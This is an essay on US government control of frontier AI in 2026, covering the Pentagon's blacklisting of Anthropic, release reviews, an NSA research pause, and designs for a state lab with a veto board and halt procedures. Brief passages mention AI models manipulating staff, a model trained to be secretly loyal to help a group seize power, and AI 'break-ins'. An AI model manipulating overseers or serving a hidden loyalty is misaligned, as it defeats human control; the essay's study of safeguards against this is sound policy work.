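On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

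The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". By April several agencies were working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

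Other agencies obeyed the president's post almost at once. The NNSA, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, issued stop-work orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is supposed to be independent, banned the use of Claude within a day. A regulator for a state AI lab would need stronger protection from presidential orders than the commission appears to have.

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin suspended the measures before her in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The older law concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

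The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under a broader law from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was also concerned that overly constrained models might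 shut down during operations.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law was aimed at deception and subversion, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts applied different laws and also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court thought it was responding to a refused contract term. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level.

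On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so. Until then the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

The majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary safety work. AI developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, and a department that wanted those requests answered might call the training manipulation. A private lab in that position can still refuse, sue and sell to other customers, as Anthropic did. The director of a state-owned lab who refused the same order could lose the job. The lab might also lose some of its staff over the order. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting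 Anthropic, even though their companies were competing with it for government work.

### Where the government wanted more caution

On 2 June Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before public release. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says he had backed out of a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier. The review is voluntary, and the government's benchmarks are classified. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the review as giving the state access to models without formal control over them. But several AI executives reportedly believed the government expected early access whether or not the order required it.

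The government was firmer with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In mid-2026 it had temporary restrictions placed on access to the model because it believed someone had found a jailbreak, but it gave no evidence or details. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to the problem. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The warning may still be accurate, but this conflict of interest is a reason for the government to publish its evidence, or at least show it to an independent reviewer. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision among themselves.

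In December the press reported that the government had also tried to slow research. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, according to a New York Times account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

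Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had prompted the request by telling the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings, but they did not announce a pause.

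The NSA had a good safety reason for its request, since encryption protects bank accounts, medical records and most internet traffic. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it gains if only its partners can continue the research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

The NSA may have gone further in private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared its role to "a secret regulatory regime". A copy of the article posted by interstice (2026) highlights its report that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. This fits the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria.

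The government was cautious about what criminals, customers and China might do with AI, but much less cautious about its own uses. If it owned a lab, it would probably guard the model weights closely and accept few limits on military work. These episodes are weaker evidence that it would halt its own projects, because private companies bore most of the cost of each delay. If it halted a state lab, the government would lose its own money and perhaps a military advantage.

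### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

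The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

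*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. It might suffer bad publicity or lose favour with officials who award contracts, but the accord does not provide for either. In Illinois, by contrast, large developers will face fines if they skip the annual audit that state law requires from 2028.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts in December may have little besides the company's own rules to judge it by. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors in their offices, so the accord will probably require more change at the other four companies.

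### Who decided and who could appeal

The Pentagon dispute was the harshest of these episodes, but also the one in which Anthropic had the clearest legal rights. Hegseth had to cite a law, and Anthropic could ask judges whether he had followed it. The government's requests for caution mostly had neither published criteria nor a route of appeal.

| Measure | Who decided | Published criteria | Appeal |
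|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designations | The head of the Pentagon | Two procurement laws | To the same official, then to the courts |
| Government-wide ban on Claude | The president | None | To the courts |
| Review before release | The companies choose whether to take part | None; the benchmarks are classified | No formal process |
| Fable 5 restriction | Unclear; probably several agencies | None | No known process |
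| Pause in cryptography research | The NSA | None | None, but the companies could decline |
| Accord deadlines | The White House task force and the companies | Control standards due in January | No penalty to appeal against |

Even the formal appeal was weak at first. The Pentagon sent Anthropic the documents supporting the designation more than two weeks after making it, and Hegseth rejected the company's request for reconsideration on 3 June. The appeals court then treated the lack of earlier notice as harmless, partly because Anthropic had already made its case to Hegseth and lost.

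Secrecy is sometimes necessary because publishing the details of a jailbreak or a weakness in encryption could help attackers. But the government could still publish the kinds of danger that justify a halt, name the official who decides, and let judges or inspectors with security clearances review the evidence. Without these measures, outsiders cannot tell whether a halt was a sound safety decision or a favour to a competitor.

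The officials in charge also have other interests in the technology. Jay Clayton, who chairs the accord's task force, is the director of national intelligence and coordinates agencies that use the companies' models. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Department of Energy has a similar conflict of interest at the weapons sites, but in AI the conflict already exists without public ownership.

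### Public shares in AI companies

Two plans from June 2026 would give the government a financial interest as well. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint board members and pay dividends to Americans. A few days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies.

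David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to Chinese-style social control. Another objection is that a government that owns shares gains when the company's profits rise, so it has a reason to avoid safety rules that delay products or add costs. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a part-owner might investigate a company less aggressively or hesitate to impose liability for harm.

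The federal government already shares in profits through a 21% corporate tax, so a small stake would change the incentive only slightly. If a company paid the full rate, a 5% stake would raise the government's total share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. A 50% stake, on the scale of Sanders's plan, would raise it to about 60 cents and change the incentive a great deal.

But even a small public stake could give a company political protection. OpenAI's Sam Altman privately pitched public ownership to officials before Sanders announced his bill, and the company reportedly discussed a 5% stake. Kalash supports limited public stakes but acknowledges that one might cost a company less than strict regulation or an antitrust case.

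Kalash proposes separating the shareholder from the regulator. A ring-fenced public fund with capped or suspended voting rights would hold the shares, so that no ministry that buys or regulates AI would control them. Independent regulators and courts would enforce the same safety, liability and competition rules on every company. The government would also promise not to rescue failed companies automatically.

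These protections would reduce the conflict but not remove it. If the fund paid dividends directly to citizens, voters would have their own reason to oppose a costly safety rule. A passive fund would do little to make a lab safer, because it could not demand more testing or a halt. The voting shares and board seats in Sanders's plan could be used to demand either, but the people casting those votes would also be responsible for the fund's dividends. Kalash's separation depends on a strong independent regulator, and the United States has no federal agency with clear legal authority over the training and release of frontier models.

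## Proposals for a government frontier lab

Proposals for a US government frontier lab differ mainly in what would happen to the private labs. The government could take over any that fail, build its own lab alongside the private ones, or replace them all with a single project.

### Three designs

Schneier and Sanders argue that frontier models lose their value within months, that the best ones are nearly interchangeable, and that free models are only a few months behind. If investors gave up on OpenAI and Anthropic for these reasons, Schneier and Sanders would have the government take over both companies. National labs would do the research, and the data centres would become utilities like waterworks, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. Investors seem unlikely to give up for now, since Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its operating expenses. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI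 Companies*, Ackerman (2026) also calls for nationalization, but on the grounds that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

Others want a public lab that competes with private ones. The journalist Ezra Klein proposed a publicly controlled frontier model in May 2026. *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026), a blog summary of Klein's essay, also lists cheap computing for universities and guaranteed markets for AI that solves public problems. Klein mainly wants AI to be useful. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024) adds the modest safety argument that a public model would set a standard of ethical development for companies to match.

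*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, sets out the fullest proposal. The government would build its own data centres and models, and would also regulate the private industry, for example by keeping cloud providers separate from model developers. Such a rule would have removed Amazon's conflict of interest when the company reportedly warned officials about a flaw in a competitor's model. Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that the government cannot do leading safety research without frontier models of its own.

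The economist Jeremy Nighohossian, in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), replies that a government model would be "obsolete before it was finished". Switzerland's Apertus did lag, which gives his claim some support, though its budget was tiny. A model that lagged could still help universities, as Klein wants, but it would be much less useful for studying the newest dangers.

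The third design is a single central project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. The government might get control without buying any company by using the Defense Production Act to reserve the necessary chips for itself, though it is disputed whether the law allows this.

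| | Failed companies become national labs | Public lab beside private ones | Single central project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The federal government; local or regional bodies for the data centres | The federal government | The federal government controls the project, but might not own every part |
| Funding | Congress for research, users' fees for computing | Congress | Not specified |
| Staff | The companies' employees, on civil service pay | New public employees | Mostly people from the companies, as officials or contractors |
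| Safety machinery | Oversight by Congress, open models | Independent oversight, strict privacy rules, regulation of private firms | Seven safety features, including a board that can refuse training runs |

Congressional oversight alone is a weak safeguard, since the nuclear weapons sites had it throughout their failures. Schneier and Sanders would also limit training according to its public costs and benefits. That could make the lab safer, but the lab would no longer be at the frontier if rivals kept training larger models.

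### The seven safety features

| Feature | What the project would have to do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report test results at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability; give staff emergency and dissent channels |
| Pause protocols | Stop when a model crosses a set risk limit, or when an employee or the president orders a halt |
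| Board oversight | Get permission from independent experts to train and use its largest models |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safety work and another estimate the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Track foreign progress and plan for crises such as theft of the weights or a coup from inside the project |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey a treaty limiting AI |
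| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI systems that do research, and how much they may speed it up |

The emergency channel would copy a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The limit on automated research is based on how much work people can check. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, human reviewers might need 30 times as many hours to keep up.

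### A board with the power to refuse

Congress would create the board by law, so a president could not abolish it by order. Appointments would follow those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where no more than three of the five members may come from one party. Unlike that board's recommendations, the AI board's decisions would be binding. The project would need the board's approval before pre-training a large model, starting the next stage of training, using the model internally, or giving it access to more systems, data or computing power.

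At each of these points, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Reactor designers already do something similar when they show that a large meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing in 2025, expects the rule to cause pauses because nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than that year's.

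The most important decisions would need a supermajority, though the paper does not specify how large. If the threshold were four votes out of five, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party. The law should set the threshold as a share of all five seats, including vacant ones. Otherwise a president could leave two seats empty and have three allies approve every decision.

The weapons sites kept working after the nuclear safety board lost its quorum in 2025, but an AI board without a quorum would halt new training if the law required the board's approval. A hostile president would therefore have more reason to fill the seats with loyal members, or to dismiss those who refused. Congress could forbid dismissal without good cause, if the courts allowed it, and require the president to choose nominees from an outside list. Even then, experts disagree so widely about AI's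 dangers that a president could probably find qualified people who saw little risk.

In a race with China, officials would tell the board that refusing approval meant losing. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but concedes that fear of a rival could still affect the board's judgement. A separate team from the one building the model would estimate China's progress, so that the builders could not exaggerate the threat to get approval. But that team might work for the Defense Department, which could have its own reasons to want the model quickly.

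A president might also order the staff to train without the board's permission. One possible defence is chips that run only with a valid licence, which the verification project would study. The paper proposes these chips for enforcing treaties, but the board could also issue licences for the project's own chips. That would make the board's refusal much harder to ignore, though the technology may take several years to develop.

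### Who can stop a training run

Any technical employee who feared an extreme and immediate danger could halt a training run by contacting a single designated colleague, who would stop it. Senior staff would take turns in this job, and the person on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, those teams would report it to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The technical team would have to present a new safety case before the board made the final decision on restarting.

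This is modelled on Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. But a spy could use false alarms to slow an AI project down. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a halt instead, though a dangerous model might act before anyone had reviewed the request. Short false alarms would also be affordable. On the computing budget estimated earlier for a state lab, leaving every machine idle for an hour would waste $2 million to $3 million.

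The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis, but could not lawfully restart training alone. A president who wanted to avoid halts might replace the designated colleague, punish employees who used the procedure, or exempt a training run by declaring it essential. Los Alamos made this kind of exception in 2004, when it continued explosive tests during the stand-down. The board should therefore appoint the designated colleague, and only the board should be able to grant exceptions.

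In a race, employees might be too afraid of delaying the project to use their power to halt it. Regular drills would help by making halts routine. The State Department already practises sending its emergency messages in under ten minutes.

### The dissent channel

Some safety problems develop too slowly, or are too disputed, to justify an emergency halt. An engineer might think, for example, that a test for deception is badly designed. The dissent channel would let employees and contractors raise such concerns and get an answer.

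The proposed process for handling objections is modeled on a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a panel of three people reviews the objection. The panelists should have relevant expertise and work outside the objector's chain of command. In the AI project, internal auditors might serve on the panel. A representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal.

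Dissenters would find it hard to stay anonymous in a small team, where colleagues might recognise their arguments. US whistleblower law also has gaps. The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints says it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use dissent channels. US law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", but an AI risk may be hard to specify in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress explicitly cover dissent channels and protect anyone who discloses information in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely.

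Even with these changes, a hostile administration could retaliate, for example by revoking a critic's security clearance. Internal auditors work for the project they would be judging, so the final appeal should go to the board or to an inspector general who reports to Congress. At Los Alamos, an inspector general from outside the laboratory exposed the unjustified firing of two investigators. In a race, a panel's decision could come too late to matter unless the disputed step had to wait for it.

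### From profit to national rivalry

The first premise of the safety argument is that a public lab would have no profit motive. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that companies have an incentive to release models without enough testing. A government lab with no customers would not have to release anything.

A government lab would probably have to beat China to AGI. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, points out that a government that justifies a project by the need to win may find it politically harder to slow down, even with a large lead. China might also respond by combining its own labs and speeding up.

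The Manhattan Project itself is a cautionary example. Several of its scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. They had even accepted a small risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere.

Private labs face both commercial pressure and rivalry with China. Public ownership would remove the commercial pressure, but a government would feel the rivalry more directly than a company does. A company can weigh the harm from a delay against the harm from an accident, while a government that fears military defeat may accept almost any risk. Federal officials at the Rocky Flats weapons plant earned no profit from production but still tolerated illegal waste storage to keep it going.

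### Stronger security and hidden failures

A second argument is that the government would protect model weights better. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an April 2025 report that compared the leading labs' security to Swiss cheese. According to that report, some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that, a year earlier, no AI company had met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a foreign state. RAND also found that companies may be unable to keep out determined states without government help.

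However, the government can help labs without owning them. Arnold would leave the labs private and impose strict rules on those with the most dangerous models, including security clearances and government audits of data centres. The state's own security record is mixed, as the break-in at the Y-12 uranium store showed. Forethought expects a single project would have more money for security and fewer systems to protect, but would attract stronger attacks, perhaps earlier. The threat of theft is therefore a weak argument for a state lab, though a good one for military-grade security.

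Secrecy also makes failures easier to hide. Private labs have reasons to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. The public learned about many of the 2026 break-ins by AI models because companies disclosed them. A classified lab could keep a similar accident secret, which would make its safety record look better than it was.

The Defense Department's inspector general already has to report to Congress twice a year, and the reports are published with sensitive material removed. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a special inspector general with AI expertise could do the same for the project. But if the lab's managers decide what counts as sensitive, they can remove the most important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment.

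### Fewer competitors and concentrated power

If the United States had only one frontier AI project, no American rival could gain by ignoring safety rules. This would remove a weakness in AI companies' safety promises. In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework still allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

This argument applies only to the central project. A public lab alongside private ones would add a competitor, and taking over OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Google and Meta competing. Even a single project might have teams that race each other. Forethought thinks that regulation could also slow the race between companies, and that competition can improve safety when customers can recognise a safer product.

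The main drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. Nobody else in the West would have comparable AI, so fewer outsiders would have the knowledge to expose abuse. The government could withhold the best models from everyone else. A small group might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, then use it to seize power. Forethought's best guess is that these dangers make centralization harmful overall, but it is very unsure.

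Rules could spread power by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by barring the project from political lobbying and from investing in the media. But a government could reverse these rules, while companies in a competitive market have to sell good models to survive. Forethought also asks what would stop a project from ignoring its limits once it became very powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the paper's scope, apart from planning for the possibility of a coup. This is a serious gap, because the board and the pause rules work only if the people running the project obey them.

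### Democratic control and political control

The last premise is that voters can hold a government lab accountable through the president, Congress and the press. Schneier and Sanders add that a public model could follow democratic values and be free of paid brand promotion.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that every choice about what the model may say would become political. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. An administration could likewise press a lab to make its model favour certain views. Nighohossian gives the example of a model trusting The Wall Street Journal or The New York Times more, depending on who is in power.

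Private owners can slant a model too, but people can compare it with others. The objection that a government could slant its model is therefore much weaker against a public lab that operates alongside private ones than against a single project. Sitaraman and Pascal accept that the government has abused its powers before, for instance by spying on civil rights leaders, and they want independent oversight for that reason.

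The democratic argument also conflicts with the board's independence. The board is useful only if it can refuse an elected president, but more independence gives voters less control over it. Democracies accept this trade-off with courts. Congress could limit the conflict by setting the acceptable level of risk in law and leaving the board to judge whether a model stays within it.

### An allied partnership

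Belfield proposes a US-led partnership with allied governments and companies, which is meant to keep the security of a central project while sharing the power. The partners would train frontier models together at heavily protected sites. They would start with a pilot project and invest more if it went well. Later they would absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries.

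The partners would also share the cost. If the trends of 2024 continued, a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations and 5 gigawatts of power, and require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Members would get access to advanced chips, giving countries a reason to join. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or country.

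Allied governments could be a stronger check than an American board because the president cannot dismiss them. But if all the hardware and model weights were in the United States, allies could object to a dangerous training run without being able to stop it. They would need a formal veto and perhaps control of some of the hardware. Sharing access would also give spies more people and places to target. Once the partnership had absorbed its rivals, it would be a monopoly even with several owners.

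### What forecasters expected

For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

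| Who builds the system | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Any government-led project | 34% |
| Two or more labs under government coordination | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| One government lab from start to finish | 4% |
| One company, nationalized during the work | 4% |
| One company, under legal compulsion | 3% |

Only the two 4% forecasts clearly involve a state-owned lab, for a combined chance of 8%. A coordinated group could also include state-owned labs, so the total could be as high as 22%. Participants doubted that a government lab could catch up in time, because such labs were far behind in computing power and especially in talent.

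If a government-led project built the system, participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46%. Given the 34% chance of a government-led project building it, the overall chance of a project under such control is about 16%. Several participants reasoned that national security would be the main motive for creating the project. Others noted that the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and that military control might exclude the foreign researchers that the leading labs depend on.

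The participants were very uncertain about the chance of a government-led project. On average, they were 90% confident that a perfectly informed forecaster would put it between 11% and 61%. The experts' estimates averaged 40% and the forecasters' 28%, and three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The historical record is also mixed. Among 35 past American innovations, the government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of the important AI developments. The forecasts also predate the events of 2026.

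Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it. That outcome does not count as a government-led project in the forecast. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the board would then have had no chance to refuse the training run.
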